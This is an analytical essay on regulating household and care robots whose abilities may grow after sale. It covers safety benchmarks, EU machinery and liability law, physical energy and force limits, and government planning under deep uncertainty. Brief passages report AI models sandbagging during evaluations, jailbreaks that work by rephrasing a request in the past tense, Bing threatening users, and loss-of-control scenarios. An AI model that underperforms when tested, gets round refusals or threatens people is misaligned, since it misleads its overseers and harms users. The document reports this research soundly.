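Physical hazard tests are also limited, because nobody can ethically let a robot drop a knife near a baby. *HazardArena* (2026) used a soft mannequin for the baby, an unlit cigarette and a power strip disconnected from the mains, with a supervisor beside an emergency stop. These trials show whether the robot starts a dangerous movement, but not what would happen if a real baby grabbed its arm.

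Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests focus on whether AI models understand danger. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built the first version partly from hospital injury reports. In the second, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, asked about common-sense risks such as handing hot coffee to a child. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots that is unrelated to the puzzle games, reports that every major 2025 model in that test broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. In July 2026, Google DeepMind added a test of whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for help when unsure, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says the company's newest model stops a humanoid when a person comes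 near. But *ARC* notes that passing such a test does not establish what a particular robot may safely do at a particular site.

Hardly any of these tests last long enough for a joint to wear out or for a family to grow careless around the robot. Robots that keep learning are even harder to test, because a robot that passes may behave differently a month later. DeepSync's *AI in robotics* (2026), a policy brief, says that no established methods exist for testing systems that learn while in use.

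### The evaluation gap

Planners face the same problem with AI in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

They give several reasons. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to, as when a model finds the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. In experiments, some models have also done worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Harm can also depend on how people use a system. In one study, language models trained to sound warm made errors such as unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than more reliable models, yet had similar benchmark scores. A maker of care robots might well want a warm manner and never see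 the extra errors in its test results. Finally, nobody can list every way a system might fail. For example, some models that refused a harmful request complied when the user put it in the past tense.

Bengio and colleagues add that finding no risk in a test does not mean the risk is low. Mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

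Test results can mislead in either direction. Benchmarks often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice, while tests for dangers can easily understate them. A robot with excellent scores may therefore be less useful than its buyer expected and still pose dangers that a regulator missed by treating the same scores as proof of safety.

### Claims that tests can support

Tests can still support claims about what a robot cannot do if the claims are narrow, leave a margin and expire. In the same way, an engineer can say that a lift carries eight people without testing every possible group of eight, because the engineer has tested it with a heavier load than it should ever carry and inspectors repeat the checks.

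METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, is an example from outside robotics. METR judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor for two dangers, automated AI research and AI systems that copy themselves and operate without human control. It stated that nothing relevant to those risks had changed in the model's design, its training incentives or what it could act on. It also estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350, so a cautious reader could plan for 350 minutes instead.

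A usable claim about the medicine cabinet might read as follows. The robot, with software version 4.2 and its standard gripper, tried to open this model of cabinet once in each of 300 homes, chosen at random from the intended market, and failed every time. Before these trials, a separate team spent two weeks trying to make it succeed, with further training and any tool from an ordinary kitchen. The testers are 95% confident that the success rate under these conditions is below 1%. The claim lapses after six months, or sooner if anyone changes the software, the gripper or the lock.

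Without knowing about the two weeks of effort, a reader couldn't tell whether the robot was incapable or the testers had given up early. The expiry date is necessary even if nobody modifies the robot, because its controller may use an AI model in a remote data centre, and that model can improve. On the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, the score of OpenAI's leading model rose from 7.8% to 62.7% within a few months.

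Testers can establish a margin most easily for the robot's physical limits. If forcing the lock takes 150 newtons and the arm can exert only 50, better software will not make the arm strong enough, though a tool such as a crowbar might let it succeed. Skill can't be measured in a unit like newtons, but testers can try the task with something more capable than the product, such as a better controller or a skilled person guiding the robot remotely. If that also fails, a software update alone is less likely to make the robot succeed, though a remote operator's failure is weak evidence in jobs that depend on touch.

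Like Yampolskiy, CFG doubts that testers can find all of a system's abilities, and it concludes that governments need safeguards that do not depend on such tests. The claim about the cabinet still holds because it concerns one named ability, but it gives no protection against a danger nobody thought to name. Companies' if-then commitments and legal conformity tests have the same weakness wherever they rely on a list of named dangers.

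Repeating the tests after every major update is practical only for modest claims. At five minutes each, 300 attempts take 25 hours of robot time, plus travel between homes. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million attempts would take about three million attempts without a failure, or more than 28 years of robot time for each new version.

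## Safety rules for robots whose later abilities are unknown

Safety engineers ask how people will use a machine and who could get hurt, then change the design to make injuries less likely. They seldom have to prove what the machine cannot do. This approach has worked well for saws, presses and food processors, whose abilities don't change after they leave the factory, but a household robot may gain new abilities after someone buys it.

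### How a maker assesses a machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets out the method in law. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. A manufacturer must first determine the machine's "limits", which here means its intended uses and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer then identifies the hazards, estimates each risk from the severity and probability of injury, decides which risks are too high, and reduces them.

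Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that is not intended in the instructions but may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, somebody will sooner or later push a carrot into a food processor with their fingers. The maker has to address this first in the design, for instance by making the feed tube too narrow for a hand, and then with protective devices, such as a switch that stops the blade when the lid comes off. A warning in the manual is only for the risk that remains. The maker can take these steps without knowing which customer will be careless, or when.

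### New skills and open-ended orders

The method needs a list of uses short enough to work through. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* points out that robot foundation models take orders such as "tidy the kitchen". The owner therefore decides what the robot does. A robot that can perform 20 actions on 100 household objects in 10 places has 20,000 possible uses, and an engineer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 3,300 hours. Some hazards arise only from a sequence of uses, as in the RoboRisk test where a robot moves a hot pan and the user then asks the robot to hand it over. Checking every sequence of two uses would mean checking 400 million ordered pairs.

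Knowing how people behave helps less with these robots than it did with the food processor. A robot can respond to an ordinary request in an unexpected way, such as putting a plastic baby's bottle on the hob when a parent asks it to warm the bottle. People can also give dangerous orders on purpose. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that researchers at Robocurve got robots to attempt dangerous tasks, and that the robots exceeded the accepted risk threshold in 27% of trials. Alexander Robey, a robot-safety researcher, says in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that shutting down at preset limits was often enough in the past because engineers could anticipate most risks.

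An update can make a robot's safety assessment out of date. If a robot is assessed in January and an update in June teaches it to chop vegetables, the assessment will not cover its use of a knife. Fair Observer's *AI Governance Must Leave the Screen and Enter the Physical World* warns that an update can change behaviour that operators thought they understood.

### What European law will require

The European Union has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards from the behaviour's intended evolution that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create danger, even while the machine is learning.

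The defined task is clear for an arm that sorts parcels, but it could be almost anything for a robot sold to do household chores. The movement space is a more useful limit, because a maker can draw it on a floor plan. The Regulation's list of definitions also omits "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the owner's home presumably qualifies, but lawyers could argue about whether the term covers one that the maker trains centrally and replaces every few months.

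A change after sale can restart the whole process if it is a "substantial modification". Anyone who makes such a change counts as the manufacturer, according to the Cypriot labour inspectors cited in Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*. But the definition covers only changes that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that add to the danger in a way that requires certain kinds of new guard or protective device, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. The maker will have planned its own vegetable-chopping update by the day of release, so the update could well fall outside the definition. Robots sold after June would need an assessment that covers knives, but it is unclear whether those already in people's kitchens would.

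The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an independent assessment for six categories of machine. Two of these involve machine learning, but only where the learned system performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping. This gives makers a reason to keep safety functions out of the learned network, which is probably good. It also means that outside assessors might never examine the network that decides what the robot does.

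The Regulation may not cover some home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and its wording leaves unclear whether a humanoid with a wireless connection is a household appliance. Other product-safety laws would still apply to an excluded robot.

The EU's AI Act was supposed to add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, including risk management and human oversight. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules. The European Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards.

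Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves machinery without binding AI-specific safeguards for two years. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, and no record shows why. The criticism is only partly fair, because the omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other products, such as toys and lifts, to the same day in August 2028. The Machinery Regulation also requires makers of self-evolving machines to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. But makers have to show the data only to national authorities that give reasons for asking, so the forklift driver would have no right to see it.

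### Standards for robots that can fall over

Laws of this kind set goals, and engineers use standards for measurements and test methods. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the workplace built around it. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work close to people, including limits on how hard they may press against or strike someone. The standard suits factories, where an engineer who knows the job can assess the finished installation, but nobody has that role in a private home.

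Engineers have usually been able to assume that a machine is safest with its power off. Under the Machinery Regulation, a normal stop ends by cutting power to the motors, a power failure must not cause danger, and a machine that could overturn needs an anchorage. A humanoid cannot satisfy all of this literally, because it falls when its motors lose power. The Regulation allows a monitored stop that keeps the motors on where the machine's operation requires it. It also excuses makers from goals that the state of the art cannot meet, provided they get as close as possible. In practice, makers of humanoids have a lot of freedom to decide what is close enough.

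More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on a standard for this problem, ISO 25785-1, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. It covers any industrial mobile robot that needs power to stay upright, whether it has two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The group aims to publish it around May 2028. Because the standard is for industrial robots, it will not directly set rules for humanoids in homes.

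Until then, manufacturers are devising their own safeguards. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes an 80-kilogram humanoid from the German company Neura Robotics. If a knee joint stops responding, the robot is designed to try to regain its balance and, failing that, to collapse onto itself. Agility Robotics keeps its humanoids inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. The makers Mint spoke to knew of no serious injuries, although one humanoid had kicked a small child during a performance in China.

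China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They include a suggested maximum speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, according to an interview in the Beijing newspaper 北京日报, *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Most of the other figures in the interview are minimum abilities, such as successfully grasping rigid objects at least 90% of the time. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports a new international standard that also covers performance, with tests of how well walking robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot could meet all these performance requirements and still be dangerous to the people who live with it.

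Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that the use of safety standards in research lags behind the technology. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, compares policies in the United States, the EU and Britain, finds that rules written for industrial robots and self-driving vehicles leave important gaps, and calls for mandatory testing and certification. Certification would probably help most with hazards that engineers already understand, such as falls and trapped fingers. To cover skills that robots gain later, certification would have to keep up with updates, but ISO committees need only review a standard every five years.

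### Who pays for behaviour that nobody foresaw

Liability law determines who pays when prevention fails. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Courts must also take into account a product's ability to keep learning or gain new features. If the June update makes the robot unsafe with knives, the maker can be liable even though the January version had no defect.

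Under the Directive, a maker can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The recitals, which guide courts but don't bind them, state that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A robot company will eventually argue that nobody could have discovered its machine's behaviour in advance, and a court will have to decide whether building such a machine was itself the defect.

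In the United States, these cases fall mainly under state tort law. A careless person is generally liable only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable, and many courts also judge a product's design by its foreseeable risks. The law professor Ryan Calo argued in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) that robots with emergent behaviour, meaning useful behaviour that nobody programmed in detail, could harm people without anyone being at fault. He later gave the example of a hybrid car that experiments with ways to save fuel. It learns that it is more efficient when it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes poison the family.

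Jack Balkin replied the same year in *The Path of Robotics Law*. He doubted that robots have essential features that determine what the law should be, and stressed how people choose to design and use them. Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) focused on the people who rely on AI systems. A user often cannot tell which output will be wrong, so it is hard to say what reasonable care would have been.

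Calo's example may be less difficult for courts than it looks, because they usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it would happen. Running an engine in a closed garage is well known to be deadly, so a company that lets software start the engine unsupervised could foresee poisoning without guessing the software's reason. The outcome then depends on how broadly a judge describes the harm, since it is always foreseeable that a robot will injure someone but hardly ever that a car will run its engine at night to save fuel. In 2014, David Vladeck proposed avoiding this difficulty by making manufacturers strictly liable for accidents that nobody can explain.

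Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* points out that the laws likely to apply have not yet been tested in these situations. It predicts that market pressure will favour quick deployment over careful engineering until regulators assign liability explicitly. Clear liability would give makers a reason to be careful, but it would not show them how to guard against a skill that nobody has imagined.

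### Limiting the body instead of predicting the mind

Rachman and colleagues write in their Google DeepMind policy essay that people must be able to predict a robot's behaviour before they can use it. They imagine a care home in 2036 where the robot's AI detects hazards, works out what each plan might lead to and picks the safest. This would be valuable if it worked, but safety would depend on the AI being right. A maker can also limit how much damage the robot's body could do if the AI were wrong.

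A moving robot's kinetic energy is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. Tesla's Optimus weighs 57 kilograms, as Jacobs reports. The table shows the energy of a humanoid of that weight, however clever its controller is.

| What the 57 kg humanoid does | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at the suggested Chinese limit near people | 0.5 m/s | 7 joules |
| Walks slowly | 1 m/s | 28 joules |
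| Runs at Tiangong Ultra's average speed in its 100-metre qualifying race | 11.3 m/s | 3,600 joules |

How much of this energy can injure someone depends on whether they are free to move. If the robot walks into a 15-kilogram toddler at 1 metre a second and the two move on together, the collision absorbs about 6 joules. A child trapped against a wall could take all 28 joules, and the motors would keep pushing. The maker therefore has to limit force and power as well as speed. A motor limited to 100 watts can add no more than 10 joules in the tenth of a second before a stop takes effect.

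The most dependable limits are in the hardware. A small motor stays weak whatever software controls it. A separate circuit can measure each joint's speed and apply a brake above a set threshold, with no connection that would let the learned controller change that threshold. The Oxford Martin School similarly proposes zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails. Amit Goel of Nvidia told Mint that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to exchange information often. This exchange is compatible with a separate safety system as long as the functional brain cannot cancel a stop.

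Safety circuits fail too, though rarely. Mantis Robotics (2026) says its robot arm's safety functions are certified to performance level d, which under ISO 13849 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If 10,000 robots ran continuously and failed at just under that rate, a safety function would fail on one of them about every four days. Someone would get hurt only if that robot also did something dangerous before anyone noticed the fault.

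A limit that applies only when the robot notices people is weaker than a cap on top speed, which still works when the robot can't see. Mantis's arm works without a fence at up to 10 metres a second and relies on sensors to adjust its speed when something comes near. As *open questions in physical ai safety* emphasises, a safety filter acts on what the robot perceives, which may differ from what is there. In Robocurve's tests, the share of trials above the risk threshold rose from 27% to 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. Those tests measured the robots' behaviour, not a separate safety filter, but a filter using the same cameras could have the same trouble.

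Physical limits also make robots less useful. China's standards suggest that a humanoid should be able to move loads of more than 15 kilograms, and lifting that much takes about 150 newtons. Lifting an 80-kilogram patient takes nearly 800 newtons. A robot too weak to crush anyone couldn't lift patients, which is some of the work care homes most need done. Makers can keep strong robots away from people, as Agility does with its cage, but not when the job is to lift a person.

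### Hazards that physical limits miss

The robots in the care home that Rachman and colleagues describe carry pots of coffee and bring residents water for their pills. A quarter-litre mug of coffee at 80°C gives off about 47,000 joules as it cools to skin temperature, over 1,600 times the robot's kinetic energy when it walks at 1 metre a second. The wrong pill can kill even though it involves almost no energy. Tools defeat force limits by concentrating the force. Fifty newtons from an open palm is a gentle push, but the same force on a square millimetre of blade produces about 5,000 times the pressure.

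For some of these dangers, engineers can build the limit into the home instead of the robot. In the essay, a resident asks for a bath that is "nice and toasty". A valve that mixes in cold water can keep the bath from scalding anyone, however the robot sets the taps. A locked dispenser can release one dose of medicine at a time, and a cup can have a lid. Somebody still has to think of each danger beforehand, but a list of the dangerous things in a home is much shorter than a list of everything a robot might learn to do with them.

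Falling is harder to contain. Optimus could release 480 joules by toppling over, as much energy as it would have when running at about 4 metres a second. Limiting its speed to half a metre a second doesn't reduce the energy of a fall, and an emergency stop that cuts the power could cause one. A safe stop for a humanoid therefore has to lower the body before the motors switch off. This requires time, working joints and a controller that still functions after the learned one has failed.

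Limits on individual robots also do not address the dangers that several robots can create together. The European Union requires makers to assess interactions between machines arranged to work as a whole, but robots from different makers may share a corridor without anyone having arranged for them to work together. If a fire cuts a care home's network and twenty robots stop to wait for instructions, they could block the way out for residents in wheelchairs, even though each robot is light and slow.

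## How governments can prepare when the limits are unknown

A government that writes rules for household robots now, while few homes have one, may guard against the wrong dangers for years. But if it waits for accident records, robots will already have injured people, and millions may be in use. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so governments can do harm by acting too early or too late.

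The range of plausible futures makes the timing even harder. Bengio and colleagues include the OECD's four scenarios for 2030, each with a description of AI's physical abilities and a historical precedent for the pace of progress.

| Scenario | Physical abilities in 2030 | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Cannot cope robustly with changing surroundings | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
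| Progress slows | Handles physical tasks only in controlled places, such as factories | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Handles some physical tasks outside controlled places | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Handles complex physical tasks in many industries, though mostly less well than people | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

A safety agency for household robots would have little to do in the first two futures and perhaps far too much in the last. Forecasters disagree about how likely AI progress is to accelerate. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while superforecasters gave it 8%.

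### Why control gets harder with time

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a related problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads, the problem people could see at the time.

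Suppose a separate braking circuit for a household robot costs $50 to include in the design and $500 to add later. Retrofitting 10,000 robots would cost $5 million, which a maker could probably afford, but retrofitting ten million would cost $5 billion. By then, care homes might also have too few night staff to manage while their robots were away for repair.

The dilemma is weaker for software, because a maker can update every connected robot overnight, and strongest for hardware, jobs and habits. Collingridge thought people should make decisions that are easy to correct, because better forecasting would not solve the problem. A government following this advice would be wary of closing its training colleges for carers, even if robots looked promising, because reopening them would take years.

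### Precaution

A government takes a precaution when it restricts something before anyone has shown that it causes harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states a mild version of this idea, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage might be serious or irreversible. Under a stricter version, a maker must prove that its product is safe before selling it.

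Precaution makes most sense when one failure could be disastrous and could follow a good record with little warning. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Partly because of these successes, engineers neglected safety warnings. By the formula for trials without a failure, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

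The strict version requires proof of a kind that tests can't provide. A regulator who insisted on it would keep out dangerous robots, but also lifting robots that could spare nurses back injuries. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add a political objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

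They also warn that limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies creates single points of failure. If one company's controller ran every household robot in a country, one flaw could affect every home at once. Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with Kapoor, quotes another complaint, from a later essay, that extraordinary interventions restrict people not directly responsible for the harm.

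These objections are much weaker against precautions that impose little burden and that a government can reverse. A speed limit for robots near children is a small burden, and regulators can raise it if it proves too strict.

### Waiting for evidence

Many politicians and researchers would rather wait for evidence. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued the same year that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before policymakers make major commitments.

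There is a good case for this. A government that believed the 2017 news story about robots replacing nearly all grounds workers might have retrained hundreds of thousands of people unnecessarily. Expensive rules are also hard to repeal once companies have built their products around them.

Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, but the company never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can count the cups a care robot drops, but they would need years to find out whether the residents it looks after had grown lonelier.

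Industries have also used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues compare recent statements about AI with similar ones about tobacco in 1965 and the climate in 1990. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The resemblance is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't show that the people asking for evidence about AI are wrong, since honest scientists ask for evidence too.

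The most useful part of their paper distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to keep records. When evidence is thin, governments may have reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they have reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the records provide the missing evidence.

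Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced systems, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine in full and five in part, while Britain had only one, a national AI institute. For household robots, such rules could require makers to register each model, report injuries and record every time a remote operator takes over.

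Makers have a reason not to keep records unless the law requires them to. Lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down dangers, since a company can lose a court case because of an engineer's worried email. Casper and colleagues propose making the records compulsory and letting courts compare each company's records with those of its competitors.

They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers. That is plausible for the giant companies that train the largest AI models, but less so for a ten-person firm that makes feeding arms for disabled people. A robot register could exempt light, slow machines.

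### Resilience without forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments focus on resilience, the capacity to limit harm and keep essential services working after a shock. They think attempts to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis. Forecasters of AI risk have neither records of millions of similar accidents, as car insurers do, nor exact rules from which to calculate the odds, as poker players do.

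Many resilience measures are useful in almost any future. A care home with enough staff on call to move its residents by hand can cope with a faulty robot update, a power cut or a flu outbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures "no regret" policies. Their examples include more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and legal protection for researchers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a complement to controls on what AI systems can do.

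However, some harms are too large or permanent for anyone to absorb. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and openly available AI models, which spread power and help defenders, but they admit that these measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend them cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

Resilience is also easy to neglect because spare staff look like waste in years without an emergency. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

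### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a named safety measure once a named capability appears. A robot maker might promise that if its robot ever opens a childproof medicine bottle in a test, it will stop selling the robot until it has added a safeguard. The maker doesn't have to predict when this will happen, and it agrees to the cost before it has a finished product to protect. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

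Such a promise works only if someone notices when its condition has been met, and tests can miss this. CFG points out that Britain's AI Safety Institute said it would not designate any system as "safe". *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies set different thresholds and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a system has crossed one.

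A company can also withdraw its promise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha and colleagues write that any slowdown under the new policy depends on rivals taking measures that others can verify.

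The change has some justification, because a company that stops alone may lose customers to less careful rivals. But a safety planner can't rely on a promise that lapses when it becomes expensive to keep. A law that applied the same threshold to every competitor would remove much of this pressure, but it would still need a regulator able to check compliance and enforce it. Mengesha and colleagues think governments have mostly left checking and enforcement out of their plans.

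### Planning for many futures at once

Mengesha and colleagues say governments usually try to predict dangers before acting, ranking them by likelihood and impact and then preparing for those at the top of the list. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this gap made the response ineffective.

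Britain's security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. The government needs a probability to apply the second rule, but it often has no sound way to estimate one for new abilities of AI systems or robots. The register also treats AI as a chronic problem, not as a possible cause of sudden emergencies.

Researchers have developed another approach, called decision making under deep uncertainty, for problems such as flood protection in the Netherlands. In outline, a government using it for household robots would do the following:

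1. List the available plans and decide which results would be unacceptable, such as care homes that cannot operate when their robots stop.
2. Describe futures that differ as much as possible, including some that seem unlikely.
3. Work out how each plan would do in each future.
4. Find the futures in which a plan fails, and change the plan to prevent the failure if the cost is reasonable.
5. Choose a robust plan, meaning one that does acceptably in many futures, and state the rule used to choose it.
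6. Name the signposts that would show the plan needs changing, and agree in advance what to do when one appears.

### The 2026 pilot

Mengesha and colleagues tried a version of this method on AI emergencies. They chose four classes of danger: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, the use of AI in biology, and the use of AI in cyberattacks. None is specific to robots, but the method does not depend on the subject.

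The team chose three two-way distinctions for each class. For loss of control, these were whether few or many actors had the AI, whether the harm was tangible or intangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. This gave eight combinations per class, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. Four classes should therefore have 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

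The grid is meant to stop planners from describing only the dangers already on their minds. In the 2000s, the United States based a list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, and 12 of them concerned terrorism, which skewed the whole list.

The team defined a government capability as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions. Does the scenario create a need for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? The rater then scores, from 1 to 3, how much the capability would help and how much harm using it would cause.

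A decision rule turns these ratings into a ranking. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is needed and scores at least 2 for help and no more than 2 for harm. A stricter rule requires a score of 3 for help, because capabilities with that score could change the course of the crisis. A minister who worries more about side effects can apply another rule to the same ratings.

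Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under most of the rules. Coordination was useful in almost every scenario but seldom decisive. Under the strict rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share.

The team also found that 62% of the loss-of-control ratings involved a required capability that a government could not put together in time, compared with 36% of the ratings for cyberattacks. One loss-of-control scenario required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with 11 of them might still fail.

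Mengesha and colleagues consider these results tentative. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and used their own team instead of a panel of outside experts. Their scores for actions that no state has tried are informed guesses. They gave every scenario equal weight, so the choice of scenarios affects the ranking, and another team would have chosen different ones. The ratings also assume a generically competent government, which not every country has.

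The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the five rules count only capabilities that score at least 2 for help, so they were always likely to produce similar rankings. "Mobilise institutions" is also broad enough to suit nearly any emergency.

Even so, they sensibly recommend a cheap first step, which is deciding now which public body would lead in each kind of crisis. Suppose a faulty update makes every robot of one model leave its home at night and walk into the road. Somebody would have to notice the pattern, order the manufacturer, which may be foreign, to stop the robots, and warn drivers. A government can assign these tasks without knowing how capable robots will become.

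### A worked example

Suppose a government has three options for general-purpose robots. It can do nothing, prepare fully now, or prepare in stages by writing draft rules and training a few inspectors who could later lead a larger agency. The invented figures below include spending, harm and lost benefits.

| Plan | Cost if robots stay limited | Cost if robots become general | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
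| No preparation | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Staged preparation | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Full preparation | 30 | 40 | 30 |

Regret is the difference between what a plan costs and what the best plan for that future would have cost. If robots become general, the best plan is full preparation, which costs 40, so doing nothing has a regret of 60. If robots stay limited, the best plan is to do nothing, so full preparation has a regret of 30. Staged preparation has a regret of 10 in either future. A government that wants to keep its largest possible regret small would choose staged preparation, and it would not need to know how likely each future is.

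A government willing to use probabilities can compare average costs. If p is the chance that robots become general, the expected costs are:

- No preparation: 100p
- Staged preparation: 10 + 40p
- Full preparation: 30 + 10p

Staged preparation is cheaper than doing nothing when p is above 1/6 and cheaper than full preparation when p is below 2/3, so two advisers who put the chance at 20% and 60% could recommend the same plan. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about baseless probabilities, because the government needs only a rough estimate of p. But the cutoffs depend on the costs, which may be as hard to estimate as p. The next table changes one cost at a time.

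| Change to the example | Plan with the smallest largest regret | Chance of general robots at which staged preparation is cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Staged | 1/6 to 2/3 |
| General robots cost an unprepared country 1,000 | Staged | About 1% to 2/3 |
| Staged preparation costs 70 if robots become general | Staged and full tie | 1/4 to 2/5 |
| Staged preparation costs 80 if robots become general | Full | Never |
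| Staged preparation costs 25 if robots stay limited | Staged | Never |

If catching up late costs enough, staged preparation is no longer a good compromise. In the last row, the two ways of choosing lead to different plans. Staged preparation still has the smallest maximum regret, but at every probability some other plan costs no more on average.

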